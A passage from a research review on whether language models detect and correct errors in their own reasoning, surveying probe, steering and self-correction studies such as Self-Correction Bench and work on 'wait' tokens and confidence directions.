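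The models may also have corrected the error without detecting it, simply by redoing the sum. The faulty trace still contains the numbers 3 and 4, and the final answer usually sets out the working again. A model that adds 3 and 4 a second time will almost certainly get 7, because it didn't make the original mistake itself. It would then be like the people whose eyes moved to the right side after a wrong glance they never noticed. Recalculation would easily explain why the models recovered in 67% to 81% of cases on GSM8K when the researchers ended the trace immediately after the false sum.

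The models' own mistakes are a better test. Phan and colleagues report a 1.9% recovery rate for R1-8B, the smallest distilled model, but that is a share of all traces, including those with nothing to correct. The trace was wrong in 17.5% of cases, with a wrong final answer in 15.6% and a right one in 1.9%. The model therefore recovered from 1.9/17.5, or about 11%, of its wrong traces. The table gives the same calculation for the other models on GSM8K.

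| Model | Right answer after an injected error (share of all traces) | Wrong traces without injection | Share of those with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 4.1% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 55% | 17.5% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 77% | 7.3% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 74% | 5.5% | 9% |

Recovery from natural errors is therefore rare, but more common than the original percentages suggest. R1-8B turned about 11% of its wrong traces into right answers but under 1% of its right traces into wrong ones, so it does not switch answers randomly at a constant rate. Some of that difference may arise because wrong traces are more common on hard problems, where answers vary more anyway.

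Phan and colleagues conclude that models don't use their ability to criticise unless someone injects an error. The result may instead arise because the problems differ. Most injected errors are in problems the model can solve, while its own wrong traces come from problems it has just failed to solve.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues then looked for a direction in the hidden states associated with silent recovery. For each of 1,000 problems, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the final answer in two runs, one that recovered from an injected error and one ordinary correct run. The average difference between the two is their critique vector. When they converted this vector into words, the top-ranked words for one model included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually".

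A probe separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, but the runs also differ in whether the trace contains a mistake. The researchers then applied the probe to runs that contained an injected error and didn't recover. It classified about two-thirds of them as recoveries, compared with 99% or more of real recoveries. The researchers treat the two-thirds result as close to guessing. A probe that responded only to recovery should have rejected nearly all of these runs, so this one seems to be responding to the mistake as well.

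A new probe, trained to separate recovered runs from unrecovered ones, all with injected errors, had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K. But its hidden states come from the final answer, which contradicts the trace in recovered runs and repeats it in unrecovered ones, so the probe may be detecting the result of the correction rather than its cause.

Steering gives better evidence. Adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after injected errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector also helped models find the first wrong step in other people's solutions. On one benchmark, adding it raised overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points in all four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Steering with the representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

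The effect was much smaller on ordinary problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, adding the vector changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. Qwen3-4B gained 5 points on GSM8K, but its score without steering was only 58% in that test, compared with 96% in the researchers' count of natural errors, so the two tests can't have used the same conditions. The vector clearly influences how models respond to mistakes that someone else has written, but there is little sign that it helps them with their own mistakes.

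### What comes before "wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for what makes a reasoning model write "wait" and backtrack. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into it. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces and took hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the trace backtracked, usually near the start of the previous sentence. For each model, they subtracted the overall average hidden state from the average of these states to get a direction.

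The direction from the base model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, and the reasoning model's own direction had about the same effect. Neither direction had this effect on the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposes an existing representation. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' suggestion that models first acquire an automatic signal about their answers, and that reasoning models then learn to act on it by backtracking.

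But nobody has shown that the two groups found the same signal, or that the "wait" direction represents an error. The direction was active throughout the traces, and its strength didn't clearly predict where the model would backtrack. Adding random noise to the hidden states also made the model produce "wait" more often, though less often than adding the direction did.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* that several processes contribute to the appearance of "wait". They broke the same reasoning model's hidden states into 32,768 features and scored how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared. They then steered the model with the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Depending on the feature, the model started again from the beginning,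 double-checked, expressed uncertainty or finished its answer.

This part of the study used a single maths problem. When Troitskii and colleagues tried four features on 100 other problems, the model wrote 21% to 45% more. Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original 81% for three features and fell to 61% for the fourth. So a state that leads to "wait" doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake, and writing more after it doesn't necessarily fix one.

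The link to the model's confidence is clearer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. Whenever a model proposed an answer in its trace, the researchers inserted a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the hidden states separately for high and low ratings and used the difference between the two averages as a confidence direction.

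They then ran the traces without the inserted sentence and steered the model's confidence at the last token of each proposed answer. Pushing towards low confidence raised the probability that the next token would be a word such as "wait" or "but" by 36 to 42 percentage points. Pushing towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. A second direction, built from the difference between proposals where the model stopped and those where it continued, changed the probability of turning back about as much but had little effect on stated confidence.

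Even without steering, two of the models were more likely to stop at points where the hidden state lay further towards high confidence along the confidence direction. This held even in traces with wrong answers, where stated confidence was unrelated to stopping. In the third model, the direction was related to the probability of writing "wait" but not to stopping.

These results are the best evidence so far that an internal evaluation affects what a reasoning model does without being told to. But the models backtracked far more often than they changed their answers. They proposed the same answer about eight times on average, and 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. Steering towards low confidence in the middle of a trace added about 2,500 tokens, while steering towards high confidence removed about 1,300, and accuracy barely changed in either case. The results are therefore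 good evidence that confidence drives checking, but much weaker evidence that it drives correction.

### Whether the signal is causal

Yuan and colleagues concluded from their failed interventions that the error signal has no causal role. The results above seem to contradict that conclusion, but part of the disagreement may come from how each group chose its direction. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are each 1 higher after wrong steps than after right ones. The first is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2, and later layers use it to determine whether the model rechecks. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and no later layer uses it.

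A linear probe trained to separate right from wrong gives each number a weight equal to the difference between its two averages divided by its variance. The weights are 1/4 for the first number and 1/0.25 = 4 for the second, so the probe relies almost entirely on the second number, which the model doesn't use. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction moves the useful first number by only 0.06. The same push along the difference between the two averages moves it by 0.71, because that direction weights both numbers equally.

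Yuan and colleagues steered with a probe's weights, while the critique, confidence and "wait" directions all came from differences between averages. This difference in method could explain why their steering had so little effect, though it wouldn't explain why their models failed to correct errors when asked. The direction that best separates correct from incorrect reasoning need not be the one the model uses. Conversely, Ward and colleagues found a direction that strongly affects behaviour but predicts it poorly.

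Successful steering can also be hard to interpret. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared directions meant to make a model perform a particular task with other directions of equal size. In a Llama model, only the intended direction had much effect. In a Qwen model, three directions built for other purposes worked at least as well as the intended one, although a random direction was much weaker. Comparing a direction with random noise is therefore not enough to show that it does what its name suggests. The vectors were also much larger than the changes that normally occur inside the models. Cheng and colleagues similarly note that their own result shows that confidence can change how often a model turns back, but does not show how much the model normally relies on confidence.

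An intervention may also be able to cause errors but not correct them. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined models just before they wrote a plus or minus sign in mathematics. Replacing one component's output with its average from correct runs did not fix wrong signs, but replacing it with the average from runs with errors pushed some models towards a wrong sign.

Another difficulty is that most of the evidence comes from prompted checks. When a prompt requires a verdict from Gemma, the model has to use whatever information it has about its answer. A model in the middle of a trace can continue even if it has the same information.

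In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant subject while it answered a question, without asking it to check its answer. In 7.4% of responses, the model broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. The researchers found 26 internal features that distinguished responses that matched the question from ones that didn't. Setting these features to zero reduced the restart rate to 5.5%, while zeroing random features of similar strength did not reduce it.

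McKenzie and colleagues then gave the off-topic text to the same model without steering it. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% of matched cases with steering. They conclude that reading the text is enough to trigger a restart, without special access to internal states. But the model can only respond to text by computing something about it, and the 26 features may be part of that computation. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for internal signals, but casts doubt on whether they contain anything a careful reader of the text would miss. It also tested responses to off-topic text, which is much easier to spot than a mistake in reasoning.

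An experiment that combined the strengths of these studies could settle the dispute. Researchers would give a model problems it usually solves and let it write its traces without interruption. They would mark every step as right or wrong, then note which wrong steps the model later corrected and how often it rewrote right ones. Just after a wrong step, they would set the error signal to the level it normally has after a right step. They would need to do this at several tokens at once, because Gemma carried the same information in two places. They would also make the opposite change after uncorrected errors and after right steps, and repeat everything with changes of the same size along other meaningful directions.

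If the signal drives correction, lowering it should reduce the 30% towards 3%, and raising it should produce more corrections after wrong steps than rewrites after right ones. If models detect errors without acting on them, the signal should be about as strong after uncorrected errors as after corrected ones, and lowering or raising it should not affect correction. If lowering the signal makes the model recheck less after both right and wrong steps, the signal controls how readily the model checks its work in general.

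## The view that most uncorrected errors were never detected

The simplest explanation for an uncorrected error is that no part of the model detected it. A model that writes "327 + 471 = 898" and carries on would then be like someone who misreads a dim letter and presses the key they intended. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why probes can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The first evidence for the view is what models write about their work as they do it.

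### Confidence at the first wrong step

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models write two confidence ratings after every step of a solution, one for that step alone and one for whether everything so far was correct. The models had 7 to 15 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions, but not to write long reasoning traces as reasoning models do.

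The models made 15,200 attempts at school word problems and medium-difficulty competition problems. Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so the model was capable of avoiding the errors it made. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, then located the first wrong step in each attempt without seeing the ratings. On 100 wrong solutions where people had marked the first error, it picked the same step 85 times.

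This produced 2,017 errors. In the table, "confidence" is the rating for everything so far, and a "drop" is a fall of at least 10 points from the previous step.

| Model | Errors | Confidence at first wrong step | Confidence in error-free solutions | Drops at wrong steps | Drops at matched right steps | AUROC within position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 489 | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
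| Llama-3.1-8B | 701 | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 761 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 66 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

The last column needs explaining. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as wrong, so wrong steps tend to come late. A step's number alone therefore predicts whether it is wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. To control for this, Theron compared only steps with the same number, and the ratings were little or no better than guessing.

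The two ratings were also inconsistent with each other. If a model's confidence in each of five steps is 95%, assuming the earlier ones are right, its confidence in all five should be about 77%. On average, Qwen's confidence in all the steps so far was 9 percentage points higher than its ratings of the individual steps implied. It seems to have been repeating a familiar number rather than calculating one.

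As with the confidence ratings that Yuan and colleagues collected, the low AUROCs could reflect tied ratings and a very strict criterion for admitting doubt. Llama's ratings vary enough to check this. If a drop counts as flagging an error, Llama flagged 8.7% of wrong steps and 4.1% of matched right ones, which gives

*d′* = z(0.087) − z(0.041) = −1.36 + 1.74 = 0.38

and a criterion of 1.55. Gemma's criterion in the trivia experiment was almost as strict, at 1.34, but its *d′* was 1.67. Strictness alone therefore can't explain Llama's result. The comparison somewhat flatters Gemma, which checked a finished answer on request and whose right and wrong answers came from different questions, some much easier than others. All of Llama's steps came from problems it sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

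Theron measured what models report, and did not look at hidden states or the probabilities of individual tokens. A model might detect an error but fail to express it as a percentage, in which case the results would fit the first view just as well. The models did correct more errors when Theron wrote a low rating into their text, so they can respond to written doubt. Reasoning models, which learn to check their work in training, might also give better ratings.

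### Errors that models repeat

If a model gives a different wrong answer each time it is asked, the variation is a sign of error, but some wrong answers don't vary. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a wrong answer self-consistent if it was the model's most probable answer and 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning. They compared models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors are self-consistent.

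Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models, using science and trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
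| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Disagreement among samples can't reveal an error when the samples agree. It is more informative that the model's own judgement also gets worse. In Fleming and Daw's terms, a self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the chooser strongly favours, and an evaluator with the same information as the chooser has no reason to reject it.

The probes did worse on these errors too, but they were still well above chance, so the hidden states contain some relevant information. That information may have little to do with self-monitoring. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Tan and colleagues gave the same questions and answers to a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and a probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.813, even though that model hadn't written the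 answers. Both probes could be picking up how hard the question is or how plausible the answer looks.

These were questions of fact, and arithmetic might be different, because a model can in principle redo a sum. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, traced how four small models check simple arithmetic. All four relied heavily on components that check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. This checking happened in the middle layers, and most of the arithmetic happened in later ones.

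A check of this kind would catch "327 + 471 = 798, so there are 898 bricks", because the two totals differ, but it would miss "327 + 471 = 898, so there are 898 bricks", where the wrong total is repeated. A model that carries its own mistake forward writes the second kind of text, so its error check could work and still miss most of the model's errors.

### Forecasting failure and detecting an error

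The main objection to the probe evidence is that a score can predict failure without responding to any mistake. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A score that indicates only whether a problem is hard would predict wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.85, even though it contains no information about what the model wrote and can't distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one on the same problem.

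The objection applies to Yuan and colleagues' prediction of wrong answers from the first step, because when that step is correct, there is no error yet to detect. Similarly, a person who reads a hard exam question and expects to get it wrong has not detected a mistake.

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes most of the effect of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues had models attempt 50 problems five times each, and compared the error scores of right and wrong attempts on problems that had both. They report Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, *d* can be converted to an AUROC for easier comparison with the results across different problems.

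| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Average score, right | Average score, wrong | *d* | AUROC implied by *d* | AUROC across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | – | – | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

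The effect sizes given in the paper's text, 0.55 to 0.83, don't match its table of results. Accounting for difficulty removes about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but much less for the 7-billion-parameter model. Difficulty therefore explains a lot of the signal in some models, but not all of it in every model.

In the one reasoning model, the probe gave correct attempts slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, but the difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.447). The probe did well across problems, so one would expect this result if it were mostly forecasting. But a study with 14 problems has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is about 0.8 or more, which is larger than the effect in any of the other models. The question therefore remains open for reasoning models.

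These scores also came from completed attempts. A wrong attempt might differ from a right one because it is longer or runs out of space, so even a clear difference in scores on the same problem doesn't show that the model responded to its mistake at the time. Orgad and colleagues' probe is better evidence that the signal isn't just a forecast of success, because it read the answer itself and could pick out a correct answer among many to the same question.

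What a probe picks up depends on its training labels. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model (3 million parameters) on a game where the player combines six numbers to reach a target. At any point, a program can work out exactly whether the remaining numbers can still reach the target. The researchers trained some probes to predict this and others to predict whether the model would eventually succeed.

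Probes could read from the hidden states both whether the model would eventually succeed and whether its current position was bad. They could predict success early on, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end. The directions for the two properties overlapped only partly, with a cosine of at most about 0.5, so the two signals are related but distinct. Yuan and colleagues labelled their traces by the final answer, so they trained their probe to predict the outcome.

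In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave hard mathematics problems to two larger reasoning models, Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. To find where each wrong trace had failed, they had the model continue from various points in it, 8 or 16 times from each point. In more than half of the wrong traces, the model had almost no chance of success even from the start. Many of these failures probably come from a lack of ability rather than a slip, and a probe can forecast them by recognising the type of problem.

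The visible text was also nearly as informative as the hidden states. A classifier that used 11 simple features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe reached 0.81 for both. Combining the two worked better than using the text alone, so the hidden states did add some information. But the gap between the probe and the text classifier is much smaller than the 0.20 that Yuan and colleagues interpreted as concealment.

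### The right answer as a runner-up

Sun and colleagues' results on addition offer a reply to the difficulty objection. A sum's difficulty might help predict that the model will get it wrong, but it can't be used to work out that the correct hundreds digit is 7. Their probes usually recovered the correct digit when the model wrote a wrong one, and the probes are unlikely to have done all of the addition themselves. So the model seems to have computed something about the right answer.

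Where Sun and colleagues read the hidden state matters, though. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes an answer, its hidden state must contain whatever the model needs to produce it. In that study, probes for the final answer scored at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, and 0.857 one token before. This could easily explain why Sun and colleagues could read the model's own digit at the equals sign, but not why they could also read the correct digit when the model was about to write a different one.

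A model can represent the right answer without having judged its own answer wrong. If the right answer is 7, the model might give "8" a probability of 50% and "7" a probability of 45%. A probe could then find the 7, but only as the runner-up in the same process that chose the 8. The model would have low first-order confidence in the 8, but nothing in it would mark the 8 as a mistake.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a small example in which a model chooses between A and B by comparing their scores. A's score is always 0. B's score is −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model therefore always answers A and is wrong whenever B is correct. A probe could identify the right answer on every one of these errors, but so could anyone who looked at B's score. The information had reached the output, and the model was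 wrong only because B's score never exceeded A's.

One test used a language model called Pythia-1.4B, which read a list of six names paired with tasks and then had to say which task went with one of the names. On the questions the model got wrong, a decoder trained on its scores for the possible answers did about as well as one trained on its final hidden state. Both did poorly, and each had only 20 training examples per answer, so the test is weak. The same comparison on three-digit additions would be more useful. If the correct digit can be decoded as accurately from the model's output probabilities as from its hidden states, then it was only a runner-up among the model's possible answers.

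### Information that became readable before it affected behaviour

EleutherAI released the Pythia models along with copies saved at many points during training. Researchers can use these copies to check when a piece of information first appears in the hidden states and when it begins to influence the output.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training between steps 1,000 and 143,000. The tasks tested whether a model would give the designated answer despite distractions or a learned preference for another one. At each point, Xun measured how well a probe could read the target from the hidden states, how well the model's output scores reflected it, and whether steering along the probe's direction changed those scores.

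The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 in every model. The output's AUROC rose much more slowly. In the largest model, it went from 0.524, barely better than guessing, to 0.909, and passed 0.9 only at the last point. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made the output worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one.

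A probe can predict the right answer almost perfectly from the hidden states of a model whose own answers are close to random. The information comes from the prompt, and the probe may only be extracting it after the model has done a little processing, so it would be odd to say that the model knows the answer and fails to act on it. An error probe could work similarly, since the question and the step together determine whether the step is wrong.

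*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found the same order of events in grammar. Early in training, the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Pythia model revealed whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model began using this to choose the verb.

The steering results are less certain. Xun added a probe's weights at one place in the model, and such a direction can miss the part of the signal that later layers use. Ravulapalli and Chadha made a much larger change, shifting the hidden state by half its size towards whichever answer their probe had decoded. At step 1,000, this corrected 3 of Pythia-1.4B's 324 errors. By the end of training, it corrected 174 of 271, compared with 21 for a shift of the same size in a random direction. In a fully trained model, information the model had not acted on could change its answer once the researchers amplified it.

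None of these tasks involved mistakes in reasoning, and Xun's advance predictions about when steering would start to work came out inconclusive. The results show that high probe accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses the information the probe reads. They favour the third view if detecting an error means responding to it, but someone who counts any readable information as detection could accept all the results and still hold the first view.

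### Scores aligned to the first wrong step

To separate forecasting from detection, researchers need to know how a probe's score changes when the model makes an error. If the score was already high and doesn't change, the probe was forecasting. If it rises at the wrong step but not at comparable correct steps, something in the model responded to the error.

Locating the error is harder than predicting a wrong answer. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, tried to find the first wrong step in solutions from existing benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, a linear probe picked the right step in 24% of cases, and a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token picked it in 46%. On another set, the probe was right in 69% of cases and the uncertainty measure in 44%. A more complex detector they trained on hidden states did well on the model it was trained on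 but failed on others, where its AUROCs were between 0.33 and 0.59. Like Theron, they counted every step after the first error as wrong, so a detector could raise its score by recognising late steps.

Subhnil and colleagues came closer to the right test. In traces that started with a reasonable chance of success, they looked for the step after which the model almost never recovered. The probe's estimate of the trace's chance of success was lower at this step than at the others. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was still lower when they compared only steps at similar positions. They found no such difference in the 4-billion-parameter model, but had only about a tenth as many traces to test.

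The drop in the larger model is a sign of detection, but it wasn't enough to find the failing step. No single probe located that step better than a rule that always guessed a point about three-quarters of the way through, or wherever such steps usually fell. Averaging five probes beat the rule in one of two versions. Subhnil and colleagues suspect their labels were too noisy because they estimated the model's chances from few continuations.

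Their failing step may also not be the first mistake. A model can make an error and still have a good chance of recovering, or choose a hopeless method without writing anything false. Each step was at least 400 tokens long, enough for many separate calculations. They compared steps within one trace, where a later step may differ from an earlier one in many other ways.

A cleaner experiment would go as follows:

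1. Give a reasoning model problems that it usually solves, and find the first wrong step in each attempt that contains one.
2. Return to the text just before that step and have the model continue again, until it writes a correct step instead.
3. Record the hidden states at the end of both versions of the step and over the next few sentences. Score them with a probe trained on single right and wrong steps from other problems.

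The two versions share the same question and the same earlier text, so the hidden states are identical up to the point where they diverge. Any forecast of failure at that point must be identical too. With invented scores, the two explanations would look like this:

| Explanation | Before the step | After the right version | After the wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe forecasts failure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
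| The model's state responds to the error | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Researchers should also give both versions to another model of similar ability and probe that model. If its probe scores rise just as much, any competent reader could detect the error from the text, and the first model has no special access to it.

Theron's data would be a good place to start. For 1,332 of the errors, it already includes a correct step at the same position in another attempt at the same problem, and all four models are freely available. Someone would still need to record the hidden states and repeat the work with a reasoning model.

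The most important comparison is between the scores for errors the model later corrects and the scores for errors it leaves uncorrected. The first view again predicts little difference. If weak signals are the problem, the score should still rise for most uncorrected errors, but less than for corrected ones. If most uncorrected errors were never detected, the score should stay flat for most of them. Researchers would have to look at individual errors to distinguish the last two explanations, because a small average rise could come from a weak response to every error or a strong response to a few.

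## What models do after an error in their reasoning

What models do after an error is another way to test the three views. If models detect errors but don't act on them, a small change in circumstances might lead them to correct mistakes they would otherwise leave. If weak signals are the cause, models should correct obvious errors and continue after subtle ones. If models never detected most of their errors, what they write after a mistake should be similar to what they write after a correct step.

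### The same error in two places

Chatbots keep track of which parts of a conversation came from the user and which from the model. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used this to present the same mistake to models in two ways. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer to it, and the model then replied. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. If a model reaches the right answer in the first version but not in the second, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

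Tsui measured the gap with what the paper calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model's final answer is right. Llama-3.1-8B solved 65.2% of a set of school word problems when the user's message contained the error, but 1.9% when its own reply contained it. Its blind spot, which is one minus the ratio of the second accuracy to the first, was 1 − 0.019/0.652 ≈ 97%.

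The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models that had not been trained to write long reasoning traces. Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows average accuracy.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91% | 50% | 96% |
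| School word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

This looks like good evidence for the first view, because models that leave an error alone can fix it after one extra word. But Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of whose text the error appears to be from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A model that receives the error in a user's message also gets a new reply, in which it can solve the problem from the beginning and may reach the right answer without noticing the error. In the other version, the reply already contains a finished answer, so the model may be most likely to stop.

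Another limitation is that every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it measures how often models correct wrong answers but not how often they change correct answers to wrong ones. "Wait" could make models more willing to revise any answer without making them better at telling right from wrong (in signal detection terms, it could shift their criterion without improving their sensitivity). Asking models to review everything can lower accuracy, as it did when Yuan and colleagues had two models review all their solutions. Adding "Wait" after correct answers and counting how many become wrong would test whether "Wait" has this effect.

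The label itself has some effect. Tsui averaged the difference between the hidden states in the two versions, at the last token of the error, and used this average to steer the model. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards the "user's message" state raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while equally strong steering in a random direction changed nothing. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state along the "user's message" direction, so it must work in some other way.

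Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in datasets of example answers used to train models. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none of these words. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from one of these two, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%, although over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics.

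Part of that reduction is an artefact of the formula, because accuracy on the word problems fell from 65% to 56% when the error was in the user's message, and this lowers the ratio. But accuracy rose from 2% to 36% when the error was in the model's reply, so most of the improvement is real. This agrees with the finding by Ye and colleagues that models need examples of correction to learn it.

### When the error is the model's own

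The main experiment used planted errors that the tested model had not made. Tsui also collected mistakes that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B corrected about 10% of its 274 mathematical mistakes, compared with 65% of the planted errors in word problems. Leaving out the two hardest sets of competition problems raised the models' rates only to between 10% and 13%.

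These percentages are a lower bound on the share of errors that a model could have fixed but didn't. Presenting the mistake as someone else's made no difference for the other 90% or so. In those cases, the model may have had no better answer, as the second view suggests, or may have been unable to detect the error wherever it appeared, as the third suggests. Even the successes may have little to do with detection, because a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by chance. Researchers could check this by measuring how often the same model solves the same problems when it starts again without seeing its earlier answer. If it also solves 10% of them that way, then presenting the error as a user's contributes nothing.

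The effect of the label resembles a result from the typing experiments, where typists' reports followed the words on the screen but their typing speed followed their real keystrokes. The models treated the same words differently depending on whose turn they appeared in, which is closer to the typists' reports than to their typing speed. This partly supports the sixth prediction, that a model's reports follow the visible text. The support is only partial because Tsui measured whether models corrected the text, not whether they accepted the mistake as theirs.

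A model's hidden states depend only on the text and its labels, so who wrote the text can't by itself affect the model's response. But experiments may plant errors that the model would almost never have written, which may make models look better at catching errors than they are.

### Wrong steps that reasoning models recover from

The blind spot nearly disappears in reasoning models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 92% of Tsui's word problems with the error in its own reply and 89% with the error in the user's message. Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning mode on or off. With the error in its own reply, its average accuracy was 12% with the mode off, 84% with it on, and 87% with it off but "Wait" added. The weights are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from whether the model goes back over its work.

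In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested what happens when an error appears midway through a long trace. They gave nine reasoning models 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each model's own correct trace at five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and added or substituted text. In one condition, the text was a wrong step written by another language model. The model then continued from each interruption eight times.

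The models nearly always recovered. For most problems, more than half of the eight continuations reached the right answer, even with the smallest model, which did worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy after up to five wrong steps when they had room to reason between the steps. When "Wait" was added after a wrong step, the share of logic problems that models recovered on rose by less than one percentage point, presumably because reasoning models already do what the word prompts other models to do.

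This seems to conflict with Phan and colleagues' finding that distilled models corrected a planted mistake within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases, although they often gave the right final answer. The style of the trace may be part of the reason. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, the share of later sentences that expressed doubt fell from 15.3% to 7.6%. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including introducing wrong steps. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 wrote the start of the trace, and the models may have continued in its more assured style. If so, whether a model corrects an error depends partly on the tone of the preceding text.

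### When the error carries through

Smaller models without this training often follow a wrong step to a wrong answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They sorted the results by whether the model ignored the altered step and reached the right answer without comment, corrected it openly, or carried it through to a wrong answer.

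| Model | Problems | Ignored | Corrected | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Exam questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Hard reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School mathematics | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam questions | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hard reasoning | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
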